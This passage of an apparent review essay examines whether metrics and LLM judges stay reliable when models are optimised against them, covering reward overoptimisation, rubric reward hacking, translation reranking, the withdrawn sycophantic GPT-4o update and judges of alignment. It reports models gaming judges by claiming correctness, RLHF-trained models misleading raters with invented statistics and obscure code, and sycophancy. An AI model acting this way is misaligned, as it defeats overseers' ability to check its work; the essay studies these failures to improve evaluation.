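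### The measurement that settles a particular comparison

Researchers have proposed ways to measure unequal treatment directly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) converts a metric's scores to the human scale, estimates its error for each translation system and reports the range of those errors. *Favi-Score* (2024) measures favouritism in preference verdicts. Both measures give more information about the risk of a wrong ranking than a correlation does, and validation studies could report them routinely. But they describe only the systems already tested, and the metric's bias may be different for a new model.

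A team can check whether bias affects a comparison between A and B by using the same kind of human-rated subset as for correcting metric scores. People rate both models' outputs on a random sample of the same inputs, and the team subtracts the human gap between the models from the metric's average gap on those inputs. The result estimates the differential bias from all causes together. Suppose a judge's scores on thousands of outputs average 4 points higher for A. If the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from −1 to 3, A's true lead is between about 1 and 5 points, so A still ranks above B. If the interval runs from 3 to 7, the true gap could be anything from a 1-point lead to a 3-point deficit, so the judge's scores can't support a claim that A is better.

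The width of the interval depends on how much the differences vary between inputs. If their standard deviation is 20 points, an interval of ±2 requires about 380 inputs, each with human ratings of both models' outputs. A sample of 30 would give about ±7, which can reveal a large bias but can't rule out one big enough to explain a 4-point lead.

Two cheaper experiments can help find the cause. The first is to rewrite some of A's answers to match B's length and layout, then score them again. This shows how much of the gap depends on presentation, as long as the content stays the same. The second is to score both models with an unrelated judge. If the two judges report very different gaps, at least one of them is biased. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both judges can make the same mistake. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the two judges closest to the voters each chose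 the wrong system in only one of the 23 pairs where voters had a statistically significant preference, and it was the same pair.

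## Does agreement survive when models are optimised for the metric?

The biases in the previous section mostly arose by accident, when a judge overrated some feature of a text that one model happened to produce more often. Optimisation makes such bias systematic. Training a model to score well on a metric, or returning the best-scoring of many outputs, favours outputs that the metric overrates as well as outputs that deserve their high scores. Agreement studies usually measure how well a metric matches human judgement on ordinary outputs, which is weak evidence about outputs chosen for their high scores.

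### Selection on a noisy score

The mildest case involves no training at all. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric's score is the quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate with quality at 0.5. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, an answer that scores *x* points above average has an expected quality above average of

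$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x=\rho^2x=0.25x.$$

Only a quarter of the metric gain is real, and the rest is error that happened to be favourable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a general version of this formula.

The best-scoring of 100 answers will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 5 points on this metric. Its quality is only about 1.25 points above average, so the metric overstates the gain from selection fourfold. A rival model that answers only once, and whose answers are 2 points better on average, would score 3 points lower on the metric even though its quality would be 0.75 points higher.

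Selecting the highest-scoring answer to each prompt also weakens the correlation between score and quality, which in this example falls from 0.5 among ordinary answers to about 0.24 among the selected ones. The selected answers all have high scores, so their scores vary less than half as much as those of ordinary answers, while their quality varies almost as much.

However, if independent error were the only problem, choosing a higher score would always raise expected quality. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in quality therefore needs another explanation.

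### Outputs that the metric overrates

A metric can be accurate on the texts used to validate it and badly wrong on others. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and dislike anything beyond that, and no answer in the validation study exceeded 300 words. A metric that gave longer answers higher scores would agree well with people in that study, but a model trained to maximise it would learn to write 1,000-word answers. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example, and had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

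Overoptimisation means raising a metric's score until the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The metric's average error for the model, *b*ᵢ in earlier sections, grows during training, so a measurement made before training soon becomes out of date.

### Training on BLEU, ROUGE and predicted preferences

Developers ran into the problem well before LLM judges existed. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 study of a US summarisation competition in which entrants tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human ratings of the systems hardly improved.

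*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a clearer experiment. The developers first trained a system to reproduce human translations, then continued with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU suited to single sentences. GLEU is the smaller of n-gram precision and recall. People then rated 500 English-to-French translations from each system on a scale of 0 to 6.

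| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points while the human rating barely moved. The developers suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that the BLEU gain might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match quality as people see it. The first two explanations are plausible. The neural system had earlier led the phrase-based system by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points, and at that rate a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by only about 0.14. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the extra training helped, and the higher BLEU score was poor evidence that it did. The developers left reinforcement learning out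 of their later experiments on Google's production data.

Training a news summariser on ROUGE-L clearly did harm in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017). The study compared three versions of the summariser. One learned to predict the words of reference summaries, one had that training followed by training on ROUGE-L alone, and one was trained on a mixture of both objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

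| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE score was the worst on both human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a motor race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while a more readable summary from the word-prediction model scored 41.6. The fragments probably increased the reward by matching words in the reference.

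Mixed training did better than word prediction on every measure, so using ROUGE as a reward can help. But in their abstract, Paulus and colleagues credit "our model" with both a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, although those results came from different versions. Only the full tables show that the version with the record score wrote the least readable summaries.

One alternative to word overlap is a metric trained on human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model, a metric whose scores guide the training of another model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a summariser's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

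The researchers varied the penalty to produce summarisers that had optimised an early version of the reward model to different degrees. People compared each one's summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement while people's preferences fell. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with those preferences, even though it had been trained on human choices.

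In another test, Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored best on either ROUGE or a reward model. Human preference peaked later, and at a much higher level, when they used the reward model. ROUGE's agreement with people also fell, from about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the original models to about 50%, or chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. That model had not been trained on ROUGE, so a metric can lose its agreement with people even when it isn't the target. The reward models still agreed with people on 62% of comparisons between the feedback-trained model's summaries.

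### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation from start to finish would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the true standard. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the large model's score to check whether "true" quality had improved.

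To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is than it was originally. When a system keeps the best-scoring of *n* outputs, the divergence depends only on *n*:

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

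$$\text{gain}=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation eventually reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, as the table shows.

| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
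| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few outputs, and the decline is slow. Choosing among 1,000 outputs takes far more computation than choosing among 16 and adds little quality. With these constants, no realistic amount of selection would make a system worse than it was originally.

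Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), and moved the model much further from the original for the same improvement. The same KL divergence is therefore not a safe limit for every method. In these experiments, a penalty on divergence worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on the training settings.

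A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so again no people judged them.

The main limitation of these curves is the lack of human ratings. The small reward models had the same kind of architecture as the large one and learned from its perfectly consistent labels, so they may have shared errors with it that people would have noticed. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where human raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The curves are good evidence for a rise followed by a fall, but a developer can't use their constants to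 decide when to stop optimising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to plan data collection.

### Choosing among candidate translations

Modern translation systems often generate many candidates and use a metric to choose one. In quality-estimation (QE) reranking, the system scores each candidate with a metric that needs no reference and returns the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate with a reference-based metric, using the other candidates as references, and returns the one with the highest average score.

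Developers know that they shouldn't report the same metric they used to choose outputs, so they usually report a different one. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether this is enough. The researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 candidate translations of each passage, then chose among them with various metrics. They also produced a translation by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. People then marked errors in the results for 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

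Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, people rated the chosen translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics scored them significantly better. The table shows how choosing with MetricX-QE changed average scores.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
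| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET (2022) | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

A developer who checked the result with xCOMET or CometKiwi would have reported an improvement, but the human raters judged these translations worse than greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that single metrics now favour fluent but inaccurate candidates. In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL gave a fluent translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen this way. The researchers think this is because older systems had more room to improve in fluency, so the gains outweighed the errors.

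The second metric is a weak check because trained metrics learn from similar ratings and make similar mistakes. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 100 answers raised quality by 1.25 points and the first metric's error by 3.75. If a second metric had errors of the same size but independent of the first's, it would show a gain of 1.25, the true value. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would show a gain of 1.25 + 0.6 × 3.75, or 3.5, nearly three times the true gain.

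In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in individual passages. When they used COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese, COMET and chrF disagreed in COMET's favour on about a third of passages. Choosing with BLEURT, a related trained metric, also inflated COMET's scores, but less. The researchers saw the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition.

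The same happened with LLM judges. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised the judge's own score from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Adding LLM judges to a panel of metrics is therefore only a partial safeguard, especially since some WMT25 participants had used one of AutoRank's judging methods as a training reward, as Kocmi and colleagues warned.

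Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the score of the metric that a system was optimised for. They learn to predict that score from other metrics' scores, using systems that were not optimised for the metric, then apply the prediction to the optimised system. On the WMT24 data, this ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The method needs no human ratings of the new system, but it can't remove errors that all the metrics share.

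Choosing with several metrics at once is more promising. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, the best method ranked the candidates on each of several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. It was significantly better than greedy decoding. A candidate must do well on many metrics to be chosen this way, so errors in any one metric have less influence. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) has a sensible evaluation design. It chose translations with CometKiwi alone, scored them with five other metrics, and had people rate the English-to-Japanese results.

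### Training against LLM judges and rubrics

For open-ended tasks, developers now often use an LLM judge as the reward, usually with a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects", each with a weight. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not.

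Optimising a model for a metric can produce improvements that experts recognise. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extracted rubrics from scientific papers and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70.0% (± 5.3 points) of their judgements. They also judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the rubric's criteria, compared with 73.8% before training. The preference is the stronger evidence, because the experts tended to accept a criterion as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly.

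Rubric training can also make responses much worse, because the weighted sum rewards a response for each thing it includes but subtracts nothing for harmful or irrelevant additions unless a criterion covers them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this effect in medical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not measure, by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different model families compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss, as we would expect if related judges share errors.

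Models can also learn to influence the judge directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that responses could earn credit just by claiming to be correct, and that scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric scores no longer separated good responses from bad ones on those prompts, even though the average score was high.

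High agreement before training did not prevent these failures in *Echo-N1* (2025) either. *Echo-N1* trained a reward model to recognise humanlike replies, for use in training a conversational model. The reward model performed reasonably on its own test, but a model trained against it learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored logical consistency. A second reward model, which was given the conversation as well as the reply, was more robust.

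A stronger judge helps, though it can fail too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training against judges that reason before scoring produced better models than training against judges that don't, as rated by a stronger "gold-standard" judge. But with enough training, even the small Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that made larger judges, including GPT-4.1, overrate its answers. A developer who used one of those larger judges for the final evaluation could easily have mistaken the exploit for an improvement.

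Some judges' preferences are doubtful even before a model is optimised for them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. Standard LLM judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, so training on their verdicts would push a model away from expert writing. When the researchers adjusted the rubrics to favour the human sections in a training set, the new rubrics also favoured human writing in papers outside that set. This is encouraging, but the experiment assumes the human versions are better. The new rubrics might partly detect signs of human authorship, which a model could learn to imitate without writing better.

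### Finding the point where training stops helping

Training on a metric often improves quality. Stiennon and colleagues' model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times its size without that training did so in 43%. Models trained this way wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage but not most of it. The same kind of training made summaries worse when the researchers pushed it too far, so its effect depends on how far a particular run has gone.

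The metric can't show whether agreement survives optimisation, because its score usually continues to rise after quality has begun to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests a useful routine. Every 20 training steps, it scored the model on unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marked as met. A widening gap gives early warning and takes few resources to measure. But the paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong, and it may share some of the training judge's errors.

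Human raters can replace the stronger judge at a few points during training. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, and raters compare each copy's answers to new prompts with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Training is still helping if the metric and the human win rate both rise. If the metric rises while the win rate levels off or falls, the developer should return to an earlier copy.

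The evaluation needs many of these ratings. If people prefer one copy to the original model 61% of the time and a later copy only 55% of the time, the evaluation needs about 1,050 comparisons for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Using the ratings to correct metric scores could reduce this number, but each copy would still need its own random subset of outputs rated by people.

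New ratings can also extend the useful part of training. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries from already optimised models and added them to the training data for later reward models, so that these could correct earlier models' errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gain, assuming that every round follows the same curve. The new reward models would correct only the overrating of unusual outputs, and selecting on noise would still have its ordinary effect.

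Selection can inflate human ratings too. If a developer saves ten equally good copies of a model, collects 400 comparisons for each and keeps the one with the highest win rate, luck alone will make that copy look almost 4 percentage points better than it is, on average. Any published claim about the chosen copy should therefore use new ratings collected after the choice.

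## What evidence supports a claim that a model has become better aligned?

Developers call a model aligned when it behaves as they and its users intend. A claim that a new version is better aligned usually names a particular behaviour, such as being more honest, less likely to help with harmful requests, or less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Such a claim still compares two models on stated inputs, so everything in the earlier sections applies to it. But the bad behaviour may be so rare that a random sample of replies contains hardly any of it. People may like the fault, as they often like flattery, so their ratings may rise as the model gets worse. And training against a fault may change its form without removing it, so a judge that recognised the old form can miss the new one.

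### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27 the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it started restoring the previous version.

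OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, "generally looked good". The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

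The training may have been part of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. If the assessment is right, the A/B test was a poor check because it partly measured the same user approval that the training had rewarded.

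Users may well have liked the model, but OpenAI needed to know whether it was good for them, which a larger A/B test would not have shown. The testers' impressions were better evidence in this case, but we hear about them only because they turned out to be right. A vague doubt is most useful as a reason to measure something new before release, such as how often the old and new models endorse the same bad plan. OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block launches over behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

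Paid raters have the same weakness as users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' study of human preference data from Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model for predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement with the user. A developer who trains a model on such preferences and then asks similar raters to compare it with another can expect them to favour the trained model.

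### Training that makes people worse at judging

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

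For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The raters were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students with programming experience. For each task, they evaluated the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct decisions.

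| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

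Training barely made the models' answers more correct, so most of the rise in approval did not reflect greater accuracy. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

The raters stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and even its incorrect programs could pass all the tests a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

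This is a problem for any method that treats human ratings as the standard. Training raised the raters' average error for the model, $c_i$ in the earlier notation. Both a blind comparison and judge scores corrected with these raters' labels would have favoured the trained versions.

The finding may not hold in other settings, because the models had about 7 billion parameters, the programming reward was artificial, and the passages were too long to read properly in three minutes. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could still tell right answers from wrong ones. The study strongly supports the claim that hurried ratings can become unreliable during training, but it is weak evidence about experts who have enough time.

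An earlier detection method, which looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A detector's success at finding planted faults is therefore poor evidence that it will find faults that arise by accident.

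Better training data has not yet prevented sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) review later work and conclude that researchers have not yet established any way to prevent it during training. They cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data still became sycophantic.

### How well judges of alignment agree with people

Several recent studies have compared LLM judges of bad behaviour with human labels. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to decide whether a reply suggested that the user had done something wrong. *PersistBench* (2026) tested for sycophancy triggered by a model's stored memories of the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a judge to check chatbot replies against rules about undesirable behaviour, and *SARSteer* (2025) used one to detect unsafe replies from models that accept speech. Pulipaka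 and colleagues had a judge score whole conversations for sycophancy.

| Behaviour | People labelled | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in conversations | Separate test set | Weighted kappa 0.63 | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Siding with the user | 300 replies | 81.5%, kappa 0.63 | 75.2% | *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* |
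| Sycophancy from memories | 50 replies | 78%, kappa 0.54 | – | *PersistBench* |
| Undesirable chatbot behaviour | 90 replies | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Unsafe replies | 500 replies | 90.8%, kappa 0.81 | – | *SARSteer* |

These judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although the second row favours the judge because it compares the judge with a majority label but compares people with other individuals. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge reached 0.75 on the validation set, but its result on the separate test set is more reliable.

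None of these figures shows whether a judge makes the same errors on two models. In *SARSteer*, people considered 186 of the 500 replies unsafe. The judge flagged 226, including 43 safe replies, and missed only 3 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* argues that a judge that exaggerates danger will, if anything, understate the benefit of the safety method under test. That would follow if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the method. The judge would then flag 13.7% of safe replies and 98.4% of unsafe ones in both cases, and any real fall in the share of unsafe replies would look about 15% smaller than it was. But the judge often flagged safe replies because they mentioned a dangerous topic. A method that taught the model to refuse without mentioning the topic would also reduce these false alarms, which could make the benefit look larger than it was.

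A judge that works well when a behaviour is common can be nearly useless when it is rare. The figures in *PersistBench* imply that people found 31 of the 50 replies sycophantic and that the judge flagged 30, including 25 of those 31. The totals were close because the judge's 5 false alarms nearly offset its 6 misses. However, those false alarms came from only 19 acceptable replies, a rate of 26%. If a model's true rate of sycophancy fell from 5% to 2%, a judge with the same error rates would flag 29% of replies before the change and 27% after, because most of the replies it flagged would be false alarms.

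Reviewing only the cases on which two judges disagree can also miss errors, because both judges may make the same mistake. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of LLM tutors, reviewed all 530 cases on which two judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. It also reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed and found 10 in which both had missed sycophancy.

High agreement can also come from a weak sample. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 replies from eight Gemini variants and reports a kappa of 0.78 between the judge and the human consensus, based on 73 replies. Keough states that he was one of the five raters, that three others were family members, and that they were not properly blind to his hypotheses. He also chose replies on which the judge's repeated votes had differed, so the sample can't show the judge's average error on ordinary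 replies. The judge was also one of the models under test, and it received the lowest sycophancy score.

Keough found that the judge's classification of replies as refusals or compliance explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores. A higher refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model flatters people less.

Changes in wording can mislead LLM judges of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised explicit content such as violence better than harmful advice in fields like finance, and that they judged the same reply inconsistently when researchers paraphrased or translated it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges often matched human labels little better than chance when attacks on a model produced replies unlike those in the judges' training data. A model that learned only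 to phrase harmful advice differently could therefore get a better safety score from such a judge.

### What counts as sycophancy

Some disagreements between judges come from how the measured behaviour is defined. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test, SycEval, in which a user disputes a model's answer to a mathematical or medical question. The test counts any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right as sycophancy. GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 exchanges as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same answers, flagged 40, and only 29 exchanges were flagged by both. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to Gemini between two releases could have reported that sycophancy had fallen by more than half even if the model had not changed.

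The researchers then read 20 exchanges that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had passed. In 9 of them the model had rightly accepted a correction. In the other 11 it had kept its correct answer, but the grader had marked the new wording as wrong.

Another test, SYCON Bench, counts how often a model changes sides under pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user eventually supplies good evidence and the model ought to reconsider. By that scoring, the model changed sides in 25 conversations, but their own judge rated 14 of those as free of sycophancy. A model could therefore improve its score on such a test by refusing to change sides even when given good evidence.

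ELEPHANT, a third test, treats acknowledging a user's feelings as one sign of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flagged all 50 replies that followed the facts and 48 of those that endorsed the user. Another of its scorers, which checks whether a reply accepts the user's view of the situation, separated the two kinds much better, flagging 10% of the first and 88% of the second. The comparison favours Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge, since they built the pairs around the distinction it makes. But it shows that a developer could lower one of ELEPHANT's scores just by making a model colder.

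Models become colder when developers push hard against sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies, with another model playing the user. They measured sycophancy in 390 scenarios. They used another 110 to measure whether the model ignored or distorted what users shared about themselves, or overrode their choices. They ran each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to put accuracy first. They also tested four of the models with a balanced prompt that asked for warmth as well.

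| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or disrespectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | Under 2% |

An evaluation that measured only sycophancy would have ranked the accuracy prompt first. The balanced prompt looks like a better compromise, but the researchers wrote it to do well on their own rubric and don't claim it would work elsewhere.

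A test with a single question would have missed most of the sycophantic failures, because in 94% of them the judge cited something the model wrote after its first reply. The failure rates don't estimate how often these models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers made two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. This made the test harder, and probably hardest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested.

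### A fall in sycophancy after correction

Suppose a developer has trained a model to be less sycophantic. On 1,000 prompts, a judge finds sycophancy in 30% of the old model's replies and 22% of the new model's. The developer draws another 200 prompts at random from the same source, and both the judge and human raters label the two models' replies. The raters find more sycophancy than the judge does, by 1 percentage point for the old model and 7 points for the new one. Perhaps the new model disagrees politely at first and gives in at the end, which the judge tends to miss.

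| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1,000 prompts | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| People minus judge, 200 prompts | +1 point | +7 points | +6 points |
| Corrected rate | 31% | 29% | −2 points |

The correction described earlier therefore reduces the fall from 8 points to 2.

The margin of error depends on how much the results vary between prompts. For each of the 1,000 prompts, the judge's paired difference is −1, 0 or 1, according to whether it flags only the old reply, both or neither, or only the new reply. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.55. For each of the 200 prompts, the paired correction is the human difference minus the judge's, and suppose its standard deviation is 0.45. The two sets of prompts are separate, so the variances add:

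$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.55^2}{1000}+\frac{0.45^2}{200}}\approx 0.036.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise.

The judge's verdicts alone would have given a fall of 8 points with an interval from about 5 to 11, which looks conclusive. With the corrected result, the developer can't yet claim an improvement. The training may still have worked, since the corrected interval includes a fall of 8 points.

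Running the judge on more prompts would hardly help, because about three quarters of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample. If the true fall were 8 points, labelling 400 prompts instead of 200 would give about an 80% chance of detecting it. Confirming a true fall of 2 points would take thousands of human-labelled prompts.

### Counting a rare behaviour

Random sampling is inefficient for rare behaviours. If a model encourages users to do something dangerous in 0.8% of its replies, 600 random replies will contain about five examples. People can find more by checking the replies a judge has flagged, but they also need to look for cases the judge has missed.

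Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 replies. People read all 100 and confirm 60. They also read 500 replies drawn at random from the 9,900 that the judge didn't flag, and find one that it should have flagged.

1. The flagged replies contain 60 cases. People read them all, so this number needs no scaling up.
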